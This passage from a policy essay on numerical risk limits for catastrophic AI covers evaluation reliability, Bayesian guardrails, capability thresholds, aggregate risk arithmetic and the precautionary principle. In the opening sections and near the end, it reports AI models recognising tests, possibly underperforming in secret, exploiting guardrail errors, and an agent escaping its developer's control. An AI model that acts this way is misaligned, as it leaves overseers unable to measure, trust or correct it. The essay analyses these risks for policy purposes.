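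The same problem affected GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote that because the model recognised tests so often, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned, meaning whether it pursued the goals its developers intended (quoted by the news site Transformer). OpenAI added that it probably could not detect the model secretly underperforming. The company later wrote, in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

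The calculation based on clean trials is less reliable if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300,000 of three million clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials support no upper bound. The developer cannot correct for this without knowing which tests the model recognised.

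If a model shows signs of recognising tests, reassuring results become less informative than worrying ones, though these signs do not prove that it behaves worse outside tests. A model that designs a working cyberattack in a test clearly has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, the developer may have used poor prompts, or the model may have held back. Capability thresholds have the same weakness because developers rely on such tests to decide whether a model has reached one.

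### Calculating a cautious upper bound

Some researchers want software to calculate an upper bound on harm for each action just before an AI takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate program, called a guardrail, that would estimate this bound and reject the action if it was above a limit.

The guardrail gives a starting probability to each of many theories about how the world works. As data arrive, theories that predicted them well become more probable. Each theory also implies some probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible. They do this because an average, even one that gives more weight to more probable theories, could be much too low if the correct theory predicts harm and most of the others do not.

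The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The example below uses invented figures.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 1 million |
| B | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 10 |

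If α is 5%, the guardrail keeps A and B but drops C, because C's 1% is less than 5% of the total. The upper bound is then 1 in 1,000. If α is 0.5%, the guardrail keeps C as well, and the bound rises to 1 in 10. The weighted average is about 1 in 900, which is slightly higher than the bound when α is 5%, so the method is cautious only if α is small enough.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%, so if the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000, α must be below 1 in 20,000. A guardrail that considers more theories usually has to give each a lower starting probability, which requires a smaller α. The guardrail then has to keep very improbable theories, and it blocks an ordinary action if any of them predicts that the action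 will cause disaster.

An experiment with a simple game showed this trade-off. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and the game exploded if a reward was too high. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like the simple average. The game had only 1,024 candidate theories, and the true one was always among them.

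The game also shows why a limit on the risk of each action is not enough. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93%. A guardrail for a frontier model would have to account for millions or billions of actions, so the limit for each would have to be extremely low.

The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The true theory has to be among the candidates from the start, which nobody can ensure for the real world. Somebody also has to define harm and supply data about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The calculations are too large to do exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and its errors could make the bound too low. The AI that proposes the actions might learn to exploit those errors.

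A simpler version applies to data that consist of independent observations from an unchanging source. Its bound holds once the guardrail has seen enough data, but the proof does not establish how much is enough. Observations of a society that is adapting to AI are not independent, and their source changes.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on the idea by proposing "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals and could serve as the guardrail for other AI systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such a predictor is itself unlikely to mislead people if its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. They reason that, to be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would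 push it towards that.

This result, too, depends on assumptions about the training. It measures safety against the best conclusion the predictor could draw from its data, and that conclusion may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse by people. A regulator estimating the chance of a biological attack needs to include both.

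### What to do without a useful bound

Poor estimates can still show that a risk is too high. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and every credible estimate is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, the model's risk is above the limit whichever estimate is right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with rough expert judgements whenever they cannot avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are very far from tiny.

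Showing that the risk is low enough is much harder. For biological catastrophes and loss of control, neither tests nor risk models can currently support an upper estimate as low as 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator must then either stop the activity, rely on a proxy such as a capability threshold, or fall back on reducing the risk as far as possible.

Precautionary bounding requires developers to stop if they cannot produce a convincing bound on the risk. This protects people even from dangers nobody has thought of. But it also stops harmless models, since their developers cannot produce a convincing bound either. Some of the missing evidence comes only from use, although a developer could gather part of it by first giving access to a few closely supervised customers.

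A capability threshold lets more models through. It can partly substitute for a limit if the regulator sets it low, at the point where a model first gives attackers real help, and does not treat a good test result as proof of safety. It is much less useful for models already above that point, unless somebody can show that their safeguards work. It also offers little protection against dangers when nobody knows which abilities to test for.

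Reducing risk as far as possible also requires estimates, but often only to rank the available measures. Suppose nobody knows whether a model's yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, but experts agree that a filter would remove between 50% and 90% of it, while a warning to users would remove at most 5%. The filter is the better measure whichever figure is right. Murray and colleagues recommend using their results for this kind of comparison, though they would not rely on the exact numbers.

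Ranking safety measures is harder when they address different dangers. A developer choosing between a filter on biological questions and better protection against model theft needs to know which danger is greater, though not exactly how great either is. Under ALARP, a ranking is not enough, because the developer must also consider cost.

Minimising is therefore the most workable of the three for choosing safeguards, but it cannot justify a release. If the filter removes 90% of the risk, the remaining yearly risk could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, and the developer may go ahead either way. A regulator who wants to set a point at which developers must stop would still need a capability threshold or another proxy.

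## Who sets the limit and how low it should be

A capability threshold can stand in for a risk limit only if somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. If a company adds safeguards only when its model helps novices with most steps of making a virus, it implicitly accepts the risk from models that help with fewer steps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability thresholds contain such hidden decisions. If a company or regulator stated the accepted probability openly, other people could examine it and object.

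As of December 2026, EU law set no numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, but that threshold is a measure of computing power. Other countries' laws appear to set no limit on the probability either. California's 2025 law on frontier models defines a catastrophe by its size, for example more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, and leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

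At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France. Choi and Rogers (2025) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* that experts were still discussing how to measure the risk when the French summit took place.

### Proposals without a number

Researchers have described unacceptable AI risks, but mostly without proposing a numerical limit. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 5% chance might not.

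Those percentages are only examples. They aren't tied to a particular period, and "serious harm" could mean almost anything, so it would be a mistake to apply them to a pandemic. Caputo and colleagues think the real cut-offs should depend on how much risk society tolerates, and add that nobody has settled how society should decide this.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. They consider the risk from biological and similar weapons intolerable when a model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and scientific literature. Their examples of more precise thresholds use letters in place of numbers, including one for AI that speeds up AI research by "y%" and makes loss of control "z%" more likely.

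Raman and colleagues favour low thresholds because estimates of likelihood are unreliable and users can get around nearly all safeguards. They therefore want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards. If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They would also act earlier on biological weapons than on cyberattacks, because a software patch is usually cheaper and faster than a physical defence against a pathogen.

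These are good reasons for a wide safety margin, but a capability threshold does not show how much risk remains, even with a margin.

### Borrowing a figure from reactors or aircraft

Regulators in other industries have chosen limits in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, and a few compared costs and benefits systematically. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many limit an individual's chance of death to one in a million per year.

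At the AI Action Summit, participants from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies and the EU AI Office discussed whether AI could have similar limits. Choi and Rogers report that some doubted it, because frontier AI keeps changing, has many uses and has caused few incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a good reason to start the discussion early, but it does not show which figure to copy.

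American nuclear rules offer two possible limits for AI. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million. Core damage can stay inside the plant, so the limit on large releases is the better comparison for an AI catastrophe. Even one in a million might be too lenient, since an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a reactor accident.

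The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour is harder to apply to AI, because models have no flight hours. If a regulator applied it to each hour that a copy of a model runs, one copy running all year would be allowed about a 1 in 114,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A million copies running all year would be allowed an average of nearly nine catastrophes a year.

### Thirty models for twenty years

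Even a yearly limit can allow a large total risk if it applies to each model separately. If each of *n* models has a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

With 30 models and 20 years, the exponent is 600.

| Limit per model per year | Comparable limit | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
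|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Core damage in an American reactor | 5.8% |
| 1 in 60,000 | None | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | Large release from an American reactor | 0.06% |

A limit of 1 in 1,000 sounds cautious for one model, but across the whole industry it makes a catastrophe almost as likely as not. The total risk also rises with the number of models, and would be 70% with 60 models instead of 30.

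Independence is a strong assumption. If all the models shared one possible flaw that would either cause a catastrophe or never cause one, adding models and years would add little to the risk from the first model, and the total could stay close to 1 in 1,000. But Caputo and colleagues warn that different systems might interact and cause unforeseen harm. A limit on each model's own risk would not cover that.

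A regulator could instead limit the risk per developer, so that a company would not gain a new allowance with every model it released. If six developers had five models each, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per developer per year would allow a 1.2% chance of catastrophe over 20 years, compared with 5.8% if the same limit applied to each model. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for all frontier AI together would allow 0.2%.

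The overall limit corresponds most closely to what the public cares about, since a pandemic does its victims the same harm even if every company kept within its own allowance. Caputo and colleagues similarly write that discussions focus on individual companies although society accepts the risk from all of them collectively. The difficulty is that somebody has to add up the risks and divide the allowance among developers.

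Risk can also build up if regulators consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different baselines, including their own previous models and those of competitors. If a rule allowed each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the last, the risk could be 6.7 times as high after 20 releases without any developer breaking the rule. A limit on marginal risk therefore needs a fixed baseline or an additional limit on total risk.

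### What people say they would accept

There is little evidence on how much AI risk the public would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) summarises the most direct evidence, a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. In the survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

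In the survey, 80% of respondents also supported delaying the development of advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. They preferred a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, but they may not find 0.5% acceptable.

A limit is hard to derive from these answers. Few people know how safe aviation is, so those who want the same safety probably want very low risk in general and do not have a particular probability in mind. And if half refused a 1% risk in return for enormous benefits, a large share of the others may have been willing to take it, although it is far above anything a regulator would allow an airline. The survey therefore supports a strict limit but does not show whether it should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

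Noetel compares these expectations with estimates by forecasters who have done well in prediction tournaments. These forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. If the risk is the same every year, that is between about 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 590 a year for all AI together. If 30 models each just met a limit of one in a million a year, their combined risk would be about 1 in 33,000 a year. The forecasters' estimates are roughly 9 to 57 times that.

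A limit of 1 in 1,000 per model, by contrast, would permit more risk than the forecasters expect without it. Thirty models at that limit would have a combined risk of about 3% a year, many times higher than even the most pessimistic of these forecasts.

According to Noetel, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. The article doesn't show how this figure was calculated, and it compares the risk of a single flight with a probability for the rest of the century. Comparing yearly risks gives a smaller gap. The article puts the chance of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, so someone who flies three times a year has a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. If an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the forecasts would imply that each person's yearly risk is between about 1 in 37,000 and 1 in 5,900. That is 270 to 1,700 times the risk from flying.

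The gap is very large on either calculation, but the forecasts are educated guesses. They are evidence that many informed people think the risk is higher than the public wants, though weaker evidence of how much higher it is.

### Who should choose

AI companies currently choose most of the limits themselves. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account. A limit that a company set for itself can therefore gain some legal force, even though nobody outside the company agreed to it.

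AI companies know their models best, so it makes sense for them to estimate risks and design safeguards. But this knowledge gives them no special authority to decide whether other people should bear those risks. A company earns money from releasing a model, while most of the victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. Caputo and colleagues therefore want the public and governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also prefer that regulators set the limits, but think companies should at least set their own until regulators do.

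In other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, weighing a technology's advantages against its dangers. Behrens and Özcan, of the think tank International Center for Future Generations, found this when they compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Companies then have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough, and public inspectors or other outside bodies check them. The same rules apply to every company of the same kind in a country, whereas AI companies mostly govern themselves.

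Many industries adopted this arrangement only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dams failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. Behrens and Özcan conclude that governments should not wait for a similar event with AI. Their argument is strongest for catastrophes so large that nobody could learn from the first one.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) recommends requiring AI developers, like manufacturers in established high-risk industries, to show that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level. A company could bear this burden of proof without having any say in what the level is.

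Experts on AI policy are less willing to leave the decision to governments alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 166 of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold.

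Another survey of experts, by Uuk and colleagues in 2024, found similar views. According to Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of those surveyed wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or release immediately when a model crosses one.

These results are compatible with public authorities making the final decision, as long as the authorities consult widely first. Somebody has to decide when the people consulted disagree. American nuclear regulators held public consultations before setting their safety goals. Unlike a survey question about a 1% risk, a consultation lets people hear the reasons for a limit and respond to them.

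The choice between an agency and a legislature is harder. An agency has specialists and can revise a limit quickly, but its officials are unelected, and the industry may gain too much influence over them. Legislators answer to voters, and EU law already treats acceptable risk as a political judgement. However, legislatures are slow, and their members have little to gain from announcing how large a chance of mass death they accept.

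An elected legislature could make the moral choice of how much risk to accept. It might decide, for example, that frontier AI as a whole may have at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in 20 years. Specialists at a regulator would then work out the limit for each model, which is about 1 in 60,000 a year for 30 models, and tighten it if the number of models grew, without needing a new law each time.

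### Accepting a risk for other people

Even a decision by an elected legislature exposes some people to a risk they never accepted. Koessler and colleagues note that consent can be a criterion for accepting risk. It works well for a patient who agrees to an operation, but it cannot work in the same way for frontier AI, because an engineered pandemic would also kill people who had refused to use AI. Giving each of them a veto would allow one person to stop every model.

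A veto for everyone would also rule out power stations, lorries and most other things that put bystanders at some risk. People usually regard such risks as fair, even without a veto, if the risk is small, those exposed share in the benefits and have some influence over the rules, and they can claim compensation if something goes wrong. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions poorly. Compensation is worthless to someone who has died, and may be impossible to pay after a catastrophe that kills millions.

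Regulators sometimes set stricter limits for people who have less choice. British limits allow workers ten times the yearly risk of death allowed for the public, and one reason to accept the difference is that workers are paid and can leave their jobs. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places like schools, hospitals and prisons. People could not move away from a pandemic that AI helped cause, so by that reasoning a limit for frontier AI should be at least as strict as the strictest limits for the public.

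The people at risk also have unequal influence over the rules. American safety goals for nuclear power cover people who live within 50 miles of a plant, nearly all of whom live under the government that sets the goals. A catastrophe caused by an American model could kill people in Kenya or Peru, who have no vote in the United States. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could afford to repair may be catastrophic in a poorer one. A legislature that considered only its own voters would therefore tend to set the limit too high.

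An international limit would give more of the people at risk a say. Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent, because many International Atomic Energy Agency standards are not binding and countries set their own detailed limits. National limits are easier to defend for reactors, whose accidents mostly harm people nearby, than for AI models that people can use anywhere.

Forbidding every risk that people haven't individually consented to would rule out much of ordinary life, so lack of consent is not a convincing reason to forbid all risk from AI. It is a good reason to keep the risk very low and to give the people exposed to it a say. It also counts heavily against letting companies choose the limit, because they can claim neither the public's consent nor its mandate.

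### Can benefits raise the limit?

People accept higher risks from activities that benefit them more, which suggests that a very beneficial technology deserves a more lenient limit. Following this idea, maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

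Counting lives instead of revenue avoids that problem but can allow a surprisingly high risk. Suppose frontier AI saved 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. A regulator that only required expected lives saved to at least equal expected deaths could allow a yearly risk of 1 in 100. Over 20 years, that would mean an 18% chance of that catastrophe.

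The calculation counts every life AI saves, including those that a safer model could save. If weaker models could save 95,000 of the 100,000, only the other 5,000 would depend on taking the extra risk. Saving those 5,000 could justify a risk of at most 1 in 2,000 a year, twenty times lower. A regulator should therefore compare the additional benefit of a more capable model with its additional risk, instead of comparing AI with no AI.

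The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the risk. A new cancer drug helps patients who can afford it, while a pandemic threatens everyone. Adding up lives saved and lost ignores this difference, which is one reason to keep a fixed upper limit on each person's risk even when the total benefit is large.

Raman and colleagues take the strictest position. They hold that no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid intolerable risks. For risks below that level, they want regulators to issue guidance on weighing risks against benefits. In practice, benefits can still affect where the limit is set, because somebody first has to decide which risks are intolerable, and a person who expects great benefits from AI may set the limit higher.

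Caputo and colleagues would include benefits in principle, since withholding a safe and useful system also does harm. But they find benefits even harder to measure than risks. Nobody can say how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or how to compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack. Until better methods exist, they want the risk tiers to focus on harm.

Caution about weighing benefits is sensible in a decision about a single model, because the developer supplies most of the evidence and has a strong incentive to promise large benefits. The case for weighing benefits is stronger when setting the general limit, which a legislature can do before it knows which company will gain from it. Even then, benefits could justify moderately more risk only if safer models could not provide them and the people exposed to the risk shared in them.

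## Catastrophic harm, the cost of delay and the case for a ban

When a safety limit for aircraft, reactors or pesticides proves too lenient, regulators can investigate the accident and tighten the limit. Nobody could do that after a catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently ended human control. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that AI differs from climate change and the loss of species because humanity "may have only one shot at getting this right".

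Smaller harms can also be irreversible, and it can then be worth giving something up to gain time. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein, an American legal scholar, borrows the idea of an option from finance, where an investor pays for the right to decide later. He argues that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should likewise give something up to keep the ability to prevent it.

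In an example with invented figures, a developer can publish a model's weights now or test the model for another year, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing brings benefits of £12 billion if the model is harmless and causes £100 billion of damage if it is dangerous, so the expected gain from publishing now is £0.8 billion. If the tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefits by £2 billion, the expected gain from waiting is £9 billion. But if the developer could recall a dangerous model after only £1 billion of damage, the expected gain from publishing now would be £10.7 billion, and publishing now would be the better choice.

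Waiting is also useful only if the developer learns something in that time. If the model can detect when it is being tested and behaves well in the tests, the developer may be as uncertain after a year as before.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for bounding risk. Minimising risk can still allow a release when the residual risk is high, and better safeguards cannot undo an irreversible catastrophe. Irreversibility is also a reason to compare the limit with an upper estimate of the risk, because it would be too late to correct a low estimate afterwards. However, the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment to be approved are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not determine how long to wait.

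### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. The argument runs as follows:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a risk of serious harm, even if nobody can show that the harm is likely.
2. Allowing a new technology creates such a risk.
3. Restricting the technology also creates such a risk, because people lose its protection or turn to a dangerous substitute.
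4. Every measure in between creates some of both risks.
5. The principle therefore forbids every possible step, including doing nothing.

Sunstein objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", not that it makes regulators too strict. The OECD makes a related point about nuclear power. It argues that real precaution has to include the climate, economic and social risks that may grow if a country uses other sources of energy. Similarly, a regulator who stops frontier AI models from answering questions about viruses makes an engineered pandemic less likely, but may also slow work on vaccines against natural ones.

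Sunstein gives psychological reasons why people still find the principle helpful. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, trust nature more than technology, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also think more about how bad an outcome would be than how unlikely it is, and they overlook the side effects of rules. These habits may explain the principle's popularity, but they do not show that any particular fear is mistaken. Judging danger by what comes easily to mind can even make people too relaxed about AI, because nobody can remember an AI catastrophe.

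The objection is stronger against some rules than others. The figures below, which are invented, show the yearly chance of a catastrophe under three policies for a model that is good at finding software flaws.

| Who gets answers about software flaws | Risk from criminals who use the answers | Risk from flaws that defenders fail to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Only defenders whom the developer has checked | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
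| Nobody | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The developer cannot follow a rule to reduce each risk as far as possible here, because the risk from criminals is lowest if the model answers nobody, while the risk from unrepaired flaws is lowest if it answers everyone. Under a bounding rule with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each risk, the model can answer the defenders the developer has checked.

The developer can avoid the contradiction by minimising the sum of the two risks. Answering only defenders who have been checked then has the lowest total, 1 in 12,000. But this requires comparable estimates of both risks, so minimising loses much of its advantage of working without numbers.

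Bounding can also rule out every policy. If the limit for each risk were 1 in 50,000, all three policies would fail. A limit of zero would nearly always rule out every option, and the strong principle in Sunstein's argument in effect sets a limit of zero. EU law mostly avoids this objection because the European Commission's guidelines reject zero risk and require authorities to compare the consequences of acting and not acting.

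### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to such criticism in 2006 with a version of the principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's illustration, in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, the second option is the maximin choice because its worst outcome is a slap rather than a bullet.

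Maximin ranks the options instead of rejecting each one that carries a risk, so it cannot forbid every course. But it is far too cautious to use for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

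Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, three of which come from the philosopher John Rawls. The conditions are that nobody has reliable probabilities, the people deciding care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees them, the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

Critics find this version sensible but nearly useless. Sunstein writes that people might as well pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, but that real disputes are about expensive precautions. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that many decision rules agree in such easy cases, so these cases do not show which rule to follow in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution.

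### Steel's test of consistency

Steel, also a philosopher, answers the paralysis objection by defining proportionality more precisely. Some defenders of the principle had replied that it applies only above a threshold of evidence. Steel points out that this is not enough, because evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may cross the same threshold.

On Steel's account, anyone who uses the principle must specify a harm, a required level of evidence and a precaution. The precaution must then pass a consistency test, which means that the same harm and evidence conditions must not also count against it. If several precautions pass, regulators should prefer the least costly one.

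Boyer's (2019) *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* quotes a version of the principle that Steel favours, under which society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to lead to catastrophe. Steel thinks this supports a carbon tax, because climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which would not be catastrophic.

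In AI, this version could justify withholding a model's answers about dangerous viruses from the general public. A permanent ban on all AI in biology might fail the consistency test, because the world might be defenceless against a natural pandemic without that AI. A ban with an exception for supervised vaccine research would pass more easily.

Steel's method is much closer to keeping risk below a limit than to reducing it as far as possible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators first choose a safety target and count failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the least demanding evidence requirement that gives consistent results. If a cheap precaution meets the target, the preference for lower costs is a reason not to demand an expensive one.

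A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague. The consistency test depends on these words, so somebody who counts a severe recession as a catastrophe could reject restrictions that somebody else would accept. The reviewer also warns of counting harms twice, because Steel wants caution both when scientists assess the evidence and when regulators act on it. An AI regulator would face this problem if evaluators reported an upper estimate of the risk and the regulator then lowered the limit to allow for the same uncertainty.

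Steel also argues that, historically, governments have often acted too late on serious environmental problems and have seldom rushed into very harmful regulation. Boyer finds this convincing for health and environmental catastrophes, but notes that Steel applies the principle more widely than the historical record supports. An engineered pandemic is close to the cases in that record, but loss of control over AI is a new kind of danger, so past delays over asbestos and air pollution are weaker evidence about it.

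### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

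In the 2024 paper, Sunstein suggests asking in such cases how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. A regulator can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but the worst case is too mild to justify giving up so much. If the worst case were human extinction, avoiding it would be well worth giving up the $2 billion.

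This rough cost-benefit test is useful for deciding which dangers most urgently need a limit on risk, but it does not produce that limit.

### Do Gardiner's conditions hold for frontier AI?

The condition that nobody has reliable probabilities fits loss of control better than cyberattack, for which there are at least data on past crimes. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually give a range. The forecasters whose estimates run from 2% to 12% by 2100 have given one. If that range is credible, maximin is unnecessary, because even 2% is far above any ordinary limit on the risk of catastrophe.

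The condition about gains is the most disputed. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as allowing that people may value the gains highly, as long as no gain could make up for the worst outcome. Many people would say that no gain could make up for extinction, but fewer would say the same of an attack that killed a thousand people, since societies accept comparable losses from traffic every year.

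The answer also depends on the precaution. A filter on dangerous questions about viruses takes nothing away from most users, so the condition holds. Halting all frontier development would mean giving up a great deal, and the condition holds only if weaker models could supply most of the same benefits.

Almost everyone agrees that an engineered pandemic or human extinction would be unacceptable, but people disagree about whether the precaution guarantees a better outcome. According to Steel's summary of Gardiner, the precaution must ensure that the catastrophe does not happen. A filter that users can get around does not ensure this, and neither does pausing AI development in one country while others continue.

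Finally, the threat must be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, reports that scholars of the principle all seem to agree on this. Misuse is realistic, because models can already carry out cyberattacks and tests could not rule out that they would help with biological weapons. Loss of control is harder to judge. The OpenAI agent's escape in the summer of 2026 showed that an AI system can act outside its developer's control. That incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control over AI in general, and experts disagree about whether the remaining steps are plausible.

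Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has assigned it a very low probability, although the argument starts by assuming that nobody can assign one.

Gardiner's conditions therefore support safeguards against pandemics and loss of control when those safeguards sacrifice little. They give much weaker support to a general halt, because people care about the benefits they would lose.

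### The case against precaution for AI

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that precaution could distort regulators' priorities and stifle innovation. It also argues that precautionary frameworks designed for older kinds of AI are poorly suited to large language models, and it recommends regulating specific applications instead of passing general rules.

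Regulating how AI is used works well when the user is a bank or a hospital that a regulator can inspect. It does much less against a terrorist, who will not register their use, or against a model that escapes during a test, before anyone has put it to use. In such cases, the developer is often the only party a regulator can reach in time.

A more serious objection is that a halt would delay medical advances. If frontier AI would save 100,000 lives a year, a ten-year halt would lead to a million preventable deaths. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the halt would save more expected lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. People who put that probability at several per cent may well think that ten years of safety research would lower it by that much. But if the halt postponed the danger without reducing it, the delay would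 be its only benefit, and the million people would still have died.

This arithmetic could also justify almost any sacrifice, because a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary loss. A regulator who relied on it would have to take every story about the end of the world seriously. The requirement that threats be realistic is meant to prevent that.

Opponents also worry that precaution protects some companies from others. The American Enterprise Institute warns that it could justify protectionist measures, and Sunstein (2003) gives the example of European farmers who invoke it against American competitors that use genetically modified crops. For AI, the burden of complying could be heaviest for newcomers. A £20 million safety assessment would take 0.1% of a year's revenue from a company that earns £20 billion, but all of the year's revenue from a company that earns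 £20 million.

Limiting the duties to frontier models removes much of this problem, because most small companies don't train them. A newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply would still be at a disadvantage. But a pandemic that a model helped cause would kill as many people whether the model came from a large company or a small one, so it would be better for the government to help pay for the assessment than to waive it.

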